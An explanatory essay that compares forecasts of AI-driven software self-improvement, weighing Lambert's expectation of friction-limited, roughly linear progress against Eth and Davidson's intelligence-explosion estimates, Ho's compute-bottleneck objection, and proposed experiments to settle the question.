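In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about language-model research, lists three conditions for a runaway loop. Models must be able to improve themselves, each generation must produce a larger improvement than the last, and the loop must not lose efficiency as it continues. He thinks friction will prevent such a loop, because adding agents and compute leads to more repeated work. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

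Agents work best with a single score, which is one source of friction. Lambert says the best researchers can make many scalable ideas work together, which requires balancing many goals at once. If agents found a hundred separate gains, someone, or a better agent, would still need to work out which ones conflict.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to surpass people at programming large groups of chips within a few years. Such work has clear measures of success, including training speed and the cost of an answer. He says companies have already cut the cost of serving a model by 10–30% after its release. He expects further gains of this kind to compound across the whole system and to take only a few years to capture. He also thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate pretraining research on the current kind of model within two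 to three years, but he doesn't expect the resulting models to be dramatically different in nature.

Eth and Davidson place fewer limits on what better software can do. They argue that new capabilities have mattered more than efficiency, and that their efficiency figures leave out some of the gains from those capabilities. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. Their estimate is for the period after AI has fully automated AI research, while Lambert's forecast and the current measurements are for the period before that.

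The disagreement is about whether, with compute fixed, better software will raise research output at least in proportion to its own improvement. Eth and Davidson think it probably will, because more efficient software lets the same compute run more AI researchers and experiments. Ho expects a shortage of compute to prevent this. Naam and Lambert doubt that AI's strength in narrow, measurable work will carry over to the rest of research. Cunningham and colleagues leave the question open because they have almost no direct data on how research output responds to better models.

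Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, though this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone achieved almost as much as doubling both, Ho's main reason for doubting an explosion would be much weaker.
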